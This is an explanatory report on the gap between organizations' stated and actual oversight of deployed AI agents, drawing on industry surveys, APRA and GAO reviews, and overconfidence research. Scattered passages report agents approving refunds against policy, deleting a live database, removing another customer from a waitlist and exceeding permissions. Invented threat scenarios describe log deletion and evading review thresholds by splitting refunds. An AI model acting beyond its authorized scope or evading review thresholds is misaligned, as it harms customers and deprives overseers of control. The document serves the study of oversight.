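# Why organizations overestimate their control over deployed AI agents

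## What control over an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending messages, changing files or issuing payments, with limited step-by-step direction. It is usually a language model connected to other programs. Someone gives it a goal, and it plans the steps and carries them out, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as already mainstream in software production, business activities and everyday personal tasks.

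Organizations that deploy agents often claim more ability to see what the agents do, keep them within limits and stop them than tests and incidents show they have. *Control* is an organization's ability to know what its agents do, limit it, stop it and undo it. *Oversight* is the set of human and technical checks meant to provide that control. An organization can have many checks and still have little control if the checks work badly.

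An invented online retailer of furniture and electronics uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and sends the money back through the payment system. Company policy requires a member of staff to review every refund above $500. For each of these, an approval prompt (a request to allow or refuse the agent's next action) appears on a reviewer's screen. The logs show a click on 94% of them, and the other 6% went out with no recorded decision. Managers expect the review to catch 95% of wrong refunds, meaning those that break the policy, go to the wrong person or are for the wrong amount, but nobody has tested whether it does.

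The retailer is fictional, but its agent is an ordinary product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertised customer service agents that could process refunds and update customer records without human involvement in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025). A year later it added agents for returns, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

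### Six abilities

Control over the refund agent consists of six abilities: knowing which agents exist, limiting their access, recording their actions, reviewing risky actions, stopping an agent, and undoing harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers all of these abilities under various headings. The document is advice and illustrates its risks with invented scenarios, so it is a good guide to what can go wrong but does not show how often it does.

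Control starts with a list of the agents a company is running, because the company cannot limit or stop an agent it does not know about. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent missing from it. The comparison matters most because some agents create sub-agents to handle pieces of a task, and operators do not always see them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) had earlier discussed identifiers that would show whether an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. At the retailer, this control might fail if the registry listed one refund agent while a trial version from the previous winter still had a working key to the payment system.

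Limiting access follows the computer security rule of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and return money to the card that paid. It does not need to change customers' bank details, and if its key allows that, the limit has failed even if no harm has occurred yet. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate scenarios, which is close to the retailer's situation, a company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and can then reach the neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the system reuses old permission decisions instead of checking each request.

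*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds that visibility into agents is limited, because they work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring and their inner workings are opaque. It also notes that developers can design agents to log their own activity automatically and in detail, which makes their actions in some ways easier to follow than those of human employees. The agencies add that logs grow huge and repetitive, and that some of the tools an agent uses operate outside the monitored system. They also advise against letting agents write to the logs at all. In another of their scenarios, an agent with broad file access installs a security patch and, at a malicious insider's request, also deletes the firewall logs. At the retailer, an incomplete log is a more likely problem. The log holds the amount and time of each refund but not the customer's message or the order data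 behind it, so an investigator can see that the agent paid $900 but has no way to find out why.

Review means that a person, or sometimes a second system, checks a risky action before it takes effect. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. The choice of threshold matters as much as the review. If only refunds above $500 need approval, an agent can pay an $800 claim as two $400 refunds and escape review without breaking any rule in the software. Something similar has apparently happened. DigitalToday, a news site relaying a CNBC story, reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer service agent that approved refunds against the refund policy. Viswesan attributed this to automated decisions in unexpected situations, not to a technical defect. The account is second-hand and omits the company's name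 and the sums.

To stop an agent, someone has to notice the problem and have a switch that works, and either can fail. The same DigitalToday article describes a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognize new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. It also cites operations experts who say that shutting down an agent can mean halting several connected workflows. Gardhouse and colleagues note that someone has to foresee and specify the events that trigger an automatic kill switch, and an agent in a novel situation may do harm that nobody listed. Even after a retailer closes its chat window, refunds already in the queue may still go out.

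Some harm remains after an agent is shut down. Rolling a system back requires a known safe state, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and there may be none after an action with irreversible effects. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. McGraw Hill's *The Business Risks of Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of press cases, describes larger losses, including a coding agent's accidental deletion of a startup's live database. For the retailer, undoing harm means recovering money from people who have already received it, and keeping good logs does not ensure that they will return it.

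### Three questions about any check

Each of these abilities depends on checks. Organizations tend to have plenty of evidence about whether a check exists on paper, some about whether staff carry it out, and very little about whether it catches what it should. The retailer, for example, has a policy document that establishes the review. Its logs record a reviewer's click on 94% of the refunds the review covers, which suggests but doesn't prove that reviewers examine them. The retailer has no evidence that reviewers recognize wrong refunds, only its managers' expectation that they do.

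An approval click is weak evidence of careful review because it looks the same whether the reviewer studied the order for five minutes or rushed through forty prompts in a morning. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge independently. They propose that organizations evaluate "reviewing power" instead of whether reviews were completed. They also note that a high approval rate is ambiguous, since reviewers who approve nearly everything may be supervising a very good agent or may have stopped reading. Their perspective paper reports no new measurements, so it gives a reason to test reviewers but doesn't estimate how many would fail.

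The law can leave the same gap. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and can override an output or halt the system. Deployers, the organizations that use these systems, must assign competent people to oversight and follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, read the Act as giving deployers no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. On that reading, the Act ensures that a system can be stopped but leaves it rather unclear whether anyone will be in a position to stop it. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

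The same three questions apply to every one of the six abilities, and the evidence that would answer them differs each time. For the retailer it might look like this:

| Ability | The check exists on paper | Staff carry it out | It catches what it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which agents exist | The company has a register | Staff update it monthly | A search of live systems finds no unlisted agent |
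| Limiting access | Policy requires least privilege | Engineers set permissions for each key | The system blocks the agent when it attempts a forbidden action |
| Recording actions | A logging standard applies | Logs accumulate every day | An investigator can reconstruct any chosen refund from the log |
| Reviewing risky actions | Refunds above $500 need approval | Reviewers click on 94% | Reviewers refuse the wrong refunds |
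| Stopping an agent | A procedure names who may shut it down | Staff hold drills | Payments cease, queued ones included |
| Undoing harm | A recovery plan exists | Staff make backups | Staff restore a lost record or recover a misdirected payment |

### The oversight gap

Stated oversight is what policies, managers or public documents say the checks achieve. Actual oversight is what the checks achieve when someone tests or observes them. Where both can take the form of a percentage, the oversight gap is the difference:

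G = S − A

S is the stated share of relevant actions that a check handles correctly, and A is the measured share. At the retailer, the relevant actions are wrong refunds above $500, which the check should refuse, and S is 95%. A has not been measured yet, so the gap between S and A is unknown. A company with no recorded failures can easily mistake an unknown gap for a gap of zero.

The logs do limit how high A can be. A reviewer catches a wrong refund only by looking at it and recognizing that it is wrong, so A is the share of wrong refunds that are reviewed multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer refuses. Unless wrong refunds are reviewed more often than other refunds, at most 94% of them are reviewed, so even flawless reviewers could not reach the managers' figure of 95%. Reviewers are also likely to miss some. If they refuse seven in ten of the wrong refunds they review, A is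 0.94 × 0.70, or about 66%, and the gap between A and the managers' figure is 29 percentage points. The seven in ten is a guess, but the retailer could measure the real rate by planting harmless wrong refunds among the genuine ones.

S and A must refer to the same check and the same actions, or the gap between them is meaningless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds above $500 are wrong, and a reviewer approves them all. The reviewer is right about 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. Subtracting that from the managers' 95% gives a gap of minus three points, which would suggest that the review did better than promised. But the 95% was a claim about wrong refunds, and the reviewer caught none of those, so A is zero and the gap is 95 points.

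Scope can also shift in a less obvious way. A manager who tells the board that "we catch 95% of wrong refunds" may mean all refunds, while the review covers only those above $500. If half of all wrong refunds fall below that threshold, even a perfect review of the rest catches only half. Someone could report either figure honestly because they describe different sets of refunds, so somebody has to decide which set S stands for before anyone measures A.

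How well an organization controls an agent also depends on where and when the agent runs. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small office shop in 2025, and the shop lost money. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, a second attempt went much better in Anthropic's own offices, with improved models and better oversight tools, including another AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These are trading results rather than catch rates for any one check, but they suggest that a good result with one group of customers may be a poor guide to results with the next. Similarly, a retailer that tested its reviewers on last year's agent and customers would have a result that may not hold this year.

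The formula counts every action equally, so a reviewer who catches nineteen wrong refunds of $510 and misses one of $40,000 scores 95%. If a few actions account for most of the possible harm, the company can weight refunds by value, as long as it does so for both S and A.

### Mistaken belief and knowing overstatement

A gap of 29 points can arise in two quite different organizations. In one, managers sincerely believe that the review catches 95% of wrong refunds, and they are mistaken. In the other, managers know or strongly suspect that it catches far fewer and tell customers, insurers or regulators 95% anyway. Writing B for the share that the managers themselves believe, the gap splits into two parts:

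G = (S − B) + (B − A)

S − B is overstatement and B − A is error. The retailer's managers believe what they say, so B equals S and the whole gap is error. If A were still 66% but they expected 75% and told their payment processor 95%, 20 points of the gap would be overstatement and 9 would be error.

Managers who are mistaken about their control need a different remedy from those who knowingly overstate it. Mistaken managers need a test and a plain report of the result, and there is a fair chance they will act on it because they wanted the review to work. The same test offers little to managers who overstate knowingly, since they already know roughly what it would show. Their incentives favor misreporting, but they might change their conduct if an outsider could check their claims and they faced a penalty for false ones.

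The two organizations are hard to tell apart from outside because both publish the same sentence. They differ in the information that the people responsible for the statement had when they made it, such as an internal test result, a reviewer's complaint, or a memo about people clicking without reading. Those people's belief is the one that counts. If a reviewer knows that nobody reads the prompts but the director who signs the assurance doesn't, the director is still mistaken.

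Some managers fall in between because they avoid testing a check that they suspect would fail. Strictly speaking, they hold no false figure, and B is vague rather than high. In practice, they are closer to the managers who overstate their control, because a company that has chosen not to test a check is unlikely to accept an offer to test it.

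## What organizations claim about their agents, and what surveys and inspectors find

Most published figures on how organizations oversee their agents come from surveys that security companies paid for. Managers answer questions about their confidence and their company's practices, and the sponsor compares the answers. Official reviews are rarer, but in 2026 Australia's financial regulator and the audit office of the US Congress each published one. None of this work measured actual oversight in the strict sense, which is the share of bad actions that a check catches. It does show how confident managers are and which checks their organizations have.

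### Confident managers and broad access

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for *Agents Without Guardrails*, a report for Cequence Security. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, they worked at organizations with 1,000 or more employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agents, so some of these organizations may not have been using agents yet.

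SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports EMA's survey results in detail. When EMA asked respondents how confident they were that their agents had no more access than they needed, 48.5% were very confident and 45.5% somewhat confident, which add up to the 94% in Cequence's headline. But when EMA asked how they set up that access, only 32.7% reported least privilege. Another 38.1% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, while 7.9% gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

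The size of the contradiction depends on whether "somewhat confident" counts as confident. The share of respondents who were at least somewhat confident exceeds the share who reported least privilege by 61 percentage points, but the gap falls to 16 points if only the very confident are counted. The two questions may also refer to different times, since TechInformed describes the access question as being about new agents. A retailer that gives each new refund agent broad access and trims it every quarter could say it was somewhat confident and not report least privilege without contradicting itself, though each agent would have too much access until its first review.

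In the same survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. This includes 29% who reported measurable impact on the organization and 36% who reported a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. These percentages are shares of all 202 respondents, which is how TechInformed and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) report them. SecureWorld describes them as shares "of those" with an out-of-scope action, which would reduce the proportion of organizations with measurable impact from 29% to 19%.

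Cequence made a similar mistake in its own release, which said that organizations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production, and 19% of respondents chose "paused indefinitely" and 12% "discontinued or abandoned". The 31% is therefore the share of respondents who chose either answer, and the share of pilots is unknown.

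Respondents to EMA's survey gave less favorable answers about recording and stopping agents. Only 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Since they reported these weaknesses themselves, they were evidently not trying to make every part of their oversight look good.

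### Visibility and unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry body, found a similar mismatch between organizations' confidence that they know which agents they have and what they later discover. In its January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The Alliance discloses that Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data.

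The 82% covers a wide range of situations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts any organization with at least one agent or workflow that security or IT did not previously know about. A bank that overlooked one automated script among hundreds of agents therefore counts the same as a bank that had no list at all. The Alliance distinguishes between knowing roughly what is running, which is enough for daily operations, and being sure that every agent is known. Many of the 68% may have meant that they knew roughly what was running.

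Discovering an unknown agent is also ambiguous evidence of poor control. A company that searches its systems thoroughly will find more forgotten agents than one that doesn't, and may then have good reason to be confident. Some of the 18% who found nothing may never have looked. A company that found an agent ten months before the survey could reasonably be confident by the time it responded, although repeated discoveries are harder to reconcile with confidence.

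The respondents were much less sure about retiring agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the survey's main report, only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents, close to the 21% that had a formal process for decommissioning them.

### Less confident managers

Other surveys found far less confidence. For *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), Okta, which sells identity software, asked 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are." In the data, finalized in June 2026, 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, 46% that they could control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorize what individual agents do. On each measure, fewer than 30% agreed strongly.

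The Cloud Security Alliance ran a second survey, this time with funding from Zenity, a company that sells agent security, and received 445 responses in September and November 2025. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence. In another Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, 18% were highly confident that their access systems could manage agent identities effectively.

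Much of the gap between 94% and 16% probably comes from differences in the questions asked. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that shows this effect within a single sample. In that survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

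| What respondents judged | Answers counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have no more access than they need | Very or somewhat confident | 94% | TechInformed |
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | Yes | 84% | Zorz |
| Visibility into agents | High confidence | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance (Token Security survey) |
| Seeing and auditing every agent action | Yes | 49% | Zorz |
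| Identifying all agents | Confident | 47% | Okta |
| Fully retiring agents | High confidence | 19% | Cloud Security Alliance (Token Security survey) |
| Managing agent identities with current systems | High confidence | 18% | Cloud Security Alliance (Strata survey) |
| Detecting threats specific to agents | High confidence | 16% | Cloud Security Alliance (Zenity survey) |

No single percentage can represent how confident organizations are about their agents, because the surveys differ in their questions, thresholds and samples. Respondents tend to be more confident when asked broadly about visibility or access than when a question contains "all", "every" or "fully". If EMA had counted only the very confident, its 94% would be 48.5%. Okta surveyed only security executives, about a quarter of them in Japan and 14% in the United States, whereas 71% of EMA's respondents worked for organizations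 with headquarters in North America.

Business managers outside security departments also want better controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The article first says that 87% think their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. It later describes the 87% as respondents who want faster authorization, and says 91% of them also want more effective controls. By that description, about 79% of the sample want both. Either figure is a large majority, but the survey covers many kinds of AI, including chatbots and predictive models.

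Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, suggest growing caution. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents already let agents make some production changes (changes to live systems) on automated test results alone, or were working toward it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share who expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% over the same month. Experience may partly explain the shift, since 61% of the August respondents who test before deployment had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that customers saw.

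A 19-point drop in one month is still weak evidence of a trend. The August survey had 140 respondents, and the two monthly surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The decline also appeared among final purchasing decision-makers, so a change in respondents' seniority does not fully explain it. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on July 23, put the share at two-thirds among 157 enterprises, so 75% may have been an unusually high starting point. The denominator may also matter, because August's 56% excludes organizations without autonomous agents, and including them lowers the figure to 47%.

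These answers complicate the idea that organizations overestimate their control. A security chief who admits to not knowing where all the agents are knows that their control is weak. If the company still assures customers that it tracks every agent, it is overstating its control, not misjudging it. The surveys cannot detect this because they record what managers tell researchers, not what companies tell customers or regulators.

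### What the surveys cannot show

Cequence, Token Security, Zenity and Okta all sell remedies for the problems in their surveys, which affects the questions they ask and how they interpret the replies. The answers can still be accurate, and the Alliance deserves some credit for disclosing its sponsors' role in the questionnaires. In *Agents Without Guardrails*, Dasher (2026), Cequence's vice president of marketing, argues that identity controls are necessary but insufficient and that companies must govern agents' behavior at the moment they act, which Cequence's product does. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, published on Token Security's site, Simko (2026) calls identity the only layer of control that works, and Token Security sells identity controls. Both start from surveys in which managers are confident despite gaps in their control.

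Such a sponsor could use almost any result to argue that managers need its product, since confident managers can be called complacent and worried ones, like those in Okta's survey, already see a problem. Even signs that oversight is working can be presented as evidence of failure. In EMA's survey, 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep pace with agents, while 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. According to SecureWorld, EMA interprets this as governance arriving late and acting as friction. But reviews exist partly to stop unsafe deployments, and it would be more worrying if an organization's reviews never stopped any.

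The samples are another weakness. If EMA had drawn its 202 respondents at random, the 32.7% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way. Cequence describes the respondents' jobs, regions and industries but doesn't mention random selection, and without it the error could be much larger, in an unknown direction. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about agent security. Large firms with more agents also have more chances to see one misbehave, so the percentage of organizations reporting a problem is a poor measure of how often any given agent misbehaves.

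Incident rates vary with the definition of an incident. The EMA survey and the Alliance's survey for Token Security both found a rate of 65%, but they counted different things. EMA counted actions outside an agent's scope, and more than half of its 65% were near misses. The Alliance counted security incidents in the past year, and none of its respondents said there had been no material business impact. Either every incident did damage or, more plausibly, respondents only considered an event an incident if it had. The Alliance's survey for Zenity found a lower incident rate, 47%, with 53% reporting that agents had exceeded their permissions. In the same press release, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, describes such violations as routine for nine in ten organizations. That figure seems to include everyone except the 8% who said their agents *never* exceed their permissions, even respondents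 who may not have known.

Percentages for a whole group also leave open whether the confident organizations are the exposed ones. The Alliance's 68% and 82% can illustrate this. Suppose 100 respondents answered both questions in those proportions. The totals fix the margins of a two-by-two table but leave a range for each cell:

| | Found unknown agents | Found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highly confident of visibility** | 50 to 68 | 0 to 18 | 68 |
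| **Not highly confident** | 14 to 32 | 0 to 18 | 32 |
| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Of the 68 confident respondents, at least 50 must have found unknown agents, because only 18 of all respondents found none. The headline contrast is sound to that extent, but the totals are not enough to show whether confidence means anything. If the overlap is 50, then 74% of the confident respondents found unknown agents, compared with all of the others, and confidence is a modest sign of better visibility. If the overlap is 68, then every confident respondent found one, compared with 44% of the others, and confidence is a warning sign. A company deciding whether to trust its managers' assurances would need to know which of these is closer to the truth.

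When the percentages are smaller, the minimum overlap can be zero. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, 16% were highly confident of detecting threats and 47% had had an incident, so it could be that none of the highly confident organizations had an incident that year. In EMA's survey, assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 61% were confident to some degree but did not report least privilege. Counting only the very confident, the minimum is about 16%.

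Okta publishes some results that combine answers to different questions. Half of the companies with "advanced" governance could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of the whole sample. But respondents rated their own governance, and Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls, which partly explains the difference. Okta also reports that security chiefs in Germany had the highest confidence in their oversight, while 58% placed their organizations in the two lowest categories of maturity. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but Germany supplied only 8.5% of the sample, or about 26 people.

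All these figures rely on one person at each company to report both how confident it is and what it does. Front-line staff might answer differently. A respondent who wrongly believes that the company enforces least privilege would report that it does, so the 33% in EMA's survey could be too high. A planted test of a company's access limits would show whether it enforces them, which no questionnaire can establish.

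### What inspectors found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a selected group of the largest ones were using AI, and it published its conclusions in a letter to the industry on April 30, 2026. APRA (2026) found that systems for managing identity and access had "not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It also found weak monitoring of AI after deployment and weak controls over decommissioning. Most of the institutions recognized that existing rules applied to AI risk, but few had put their governance into practice.

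APRA's clearest example of a check that exists mainly on paper concerned staff use of AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, institutions relied on policy instructions or on detecting such use afterward, and had no technical restriction to prevent it. APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, which left boards with few independent sources of information. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not examine the main risks closely enough.

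APRA sells no software and regulates the institutions it reviewed, but its letter only summarizes weaknesses. It names no institutions and gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how many institutions had each weakness. It also does not describe any tests in which inspectors had an agent attempt a forbidden action. Because APRA chose large institutions, the results may not apply to smaller ones, although APRA suggests that firms at an earlier stage can learn from them. In its media release about the letter, APRA (2026) said it was not proposing new requirements for now but expected significant improvement in firms' ability to monitor and control the technology.

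The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a complete inventory of its AI. The IRS requires its units to list all their AI in this internal inventory, which held 126 active use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that might have been left out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the inventory omitted several AI tools that the criminal investigation unit uses to gather online information that helps build cases. GAO had already found that the inventory omitted the AI that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics.

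The omissions had ordinary causes. Officials responsible for the omitted tools knew about the governance process but did not realize it applied to AI from contractors. Those handling the ID.me contract did not know the company was using AI. Criminal investigation officials thought the federal reporting rules were unclear about commercial tools and worried about revealing sensitive information outside law enforcement. The governance team had lost staff and suspended its quality reviews in early 2025. Sixty-two entries had at least one defect, and over a quarter of the use cases listed no expected benefit. The team had knowingly accepted partial entries because it thought an incomplete record was better than none.

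This is the closest any of these sources comes to measuring an oversight gap. The policy requires the inventory to list every use, so its stated coverage is 100%. The criminal investigation unit told GAO that it planned to add seven more use cases. If all seven were active in June 2025, the list covered at most 126 of 133, or about 95%. True coverage may well be lower, because nobody had searched thousands of the agency's contracting documents for AI, and no one can calculate the rate without knowing how many tools exist. A simple count also understates the problem, because the missing tools included several kinds of law enforcement AI that federal guidance presumes to be high-impact.

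The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and clarified its policy on contractors and sensitive uses in February 2026. Other federal agencies have had similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported using or planning to use AI. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Both GAO reviews cover AI tools in general, many of which only sort or predict, so they are indirect evidence about agents. But an agency that loses track of a contractor's identity software could lose track of a contractor's agent in the same way.

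### How far the surveys and the inspectors agree

The surveys and the official reviews find broadly similar weaknesses. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, says the gap is between what organizations write down and what they enforce, and APRA independently criticized the same reliance on policy. The Alliance's survey found incomplete lists of AI, which also turned up at the IRS, and poor decommissioning, which also turned up at the Australian institutions. Because APRA and GAO had no product to sell, these matches make it unlikely that vendors invented the problems. They lend much less support to the vendors' percentages, since neither review shows whether the share of organizations enforcing least privilege is nearer 33% or 60%.

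The sources agree least about how confident organizations are. APRA describes boards that lack the technical knowledge to challenge management, and GAO describes officials who did not know that a rule applied to them. Such people could easily overestimate their control, but not knowing about a tool is different from firmly believing that the inventory is complete. The evidence for that belief comes from the surveys, and it varies greatly with the question asked. GAO could have compared belief with fact at one organization if it had asked IRS officials to estimate how complete their inventory was before its auditors looked for missing tools.

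## Why managers are too sure of their own control

The surveys of agent oversight recorded what managers believe but didn't check whether they were right. Psychologists and economists have compared people's beliefs with the facts many times, mostly using quizzes, games of chance and stock market forecasts. Their results help explain how a manager could sincerely expect a review to catch 95% of wrong refunds when it catches 66%. They also show that people sometimes underestimate their control.

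### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers have called "overconfidence." *Overestimation* is rating one's own performance, chance of success or level of control higher than it is. A student overestimates her score if she thinks she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got only three right. *Overplacement* is wrongly ranking oneself above others, as when a student believes he came top of a class in which half the students beat him. *Overprecision* is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to answer questions, such as the length of the Nile, with a range. The ranges that people say they are 90% sure of contain the right answer less than half the time.

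Managers can make all three errors about agents. At the fictional retailer, they might look like this:

| A manager's claim | Possible error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our review catches 95% of wrong refunds." | Overestimation | A test finds that it catches 66% |
| "We control our agents better than our competitors do." | Overplacement | The same test gives most competitors a higher score |
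| "I am 90% sure the rate is between 93% and 97%." | Overprecision | Across many such ranges, far fewer than 90% contain the measured rate |

When managers believe a check achieves more than it does, the difference, B − A, is overestimation. Establishing overprecision takes more than one test, because even a well-calibrated manager's 90% ranges miss the true value one time in ten.

The EMA survey's question about confidence in agents' access doesn't distinguish overestimation from overprecision. A respondent who answers "very confident" may be overrating the company's access limits, or may be too sure of a reasonable guess. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of psychology studies of overestimation have the same problem, because they asked people how sure they were of individual answers.

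The errors do not rise and fall together either. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance and believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this by incomplete information. A person starts with an expectation, receives an imperfect signal of how things went, and settles somewhere in between:

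Estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × signal

The weight w that a manager gives to prior expectations lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the signal is less reliable. Suppose a manager expects reviews in general to catch 80% of errors, and gives that expectation and the evidence equal weight (w = 0.5). If the retailer's review catches 50%, the manager will on average estimate 65%, which is 15 points too high. If it catches 96%, the manager will on average estimate 88%, which is 8 points too low. Managers can make both mistakes without being vain. A manager with no evidence at all has a w of 1 and goes on believing 80%, however good the review is.

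### The finance chiefs' forecasts

The best evidence about senior managers concerns overprecision. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked the executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval.

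Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, and intervals make it easy to calculate as a hit rate:

H = forecasts whose interval contained the actual return ÷ all forecasts

An executive who gave limits of −3% and 12%, close to the survey's averages, would score a hit if the market returned 8% and a miss if it returned 15% or −10%. If executives were well calibrated, about 80% of their forecasts would be hits. Ben-David and colleagues collected 13,346 one-year forecasts and found that 36.3% were hits.

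The return came in below the low limit for 30.5% of forecasts and above the high limit for 33.2%, when each figure should have been 10%. The intervals were too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. Only about 3% of the executives gave a range that wide. The executives were worst calibrated when they had the most reason for doubt. Their hit rate fell to 23% in quarters when investors expected more volatility than usual, compared with 59% in the calm market from mid-2003 to late 2006.

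The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and the one-year periods overlap, so a single crash could turn hundreds of forecasts into misses. After adjusting for the overlap, the researchers put the standard error at 7.8 percentage points, and the hit rate still fell short of 80% by more than five times that. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted replied, but the researchers found no sign that poorly calibrated executives were more likely to reply. To test whether weak arithmetic explained the poor calibration, they asked how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled annually. Just over half of the respondents came within a year of the right answer, 20, and the size of a respondent's error was not significantly related to the width of their intervals. A Japanese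 study that repeated many of the tests on chief executives also found a hit rate of 36.3%.

Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for returns on their own firms' projects. The researchers report in a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, that the executives' ranges implied a volatility of 5.3% for these projects, against 36.5% for listed companies' returns on invested capital. The benchmark is rough because it compares projects with whole companies, but the difference is very large.

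The executives were far too certain of each forecast, but this doesn't show that they were too optimistic. In a longer run of the same survey, their average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%. Overprecision therefore doesn't establish that managers overestimate their control over agents, though it does suggest that those who misjudge it will be too sure of their estimate.

### Why experience corrects the error slowly

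Finance chiefs learn every year whether the market was within their range, but their hit rate was lower in later surveys. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey to 2017 and followed executives who answered repeatedly. The hit rate in the newer surveys was 24.0%, which lowered the rate for the whole period to 31.5%.

The data include 4,643 cases with an executive's interval, the return that followed and the executive's next interval. After a miss, the average executive widened the interval by about 2 points, from a starting width of 12.3. Past returns implied a width of about 40.6, which would take some fourteen misses in a row to reach at that pace. After a hit, the average executive narrowed the next interval by about 5.6 points, so one hit could undo the widening from more than one miss. Part of both changes may just be executives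 returning to their usual width after an unusually narrow or wide interval.

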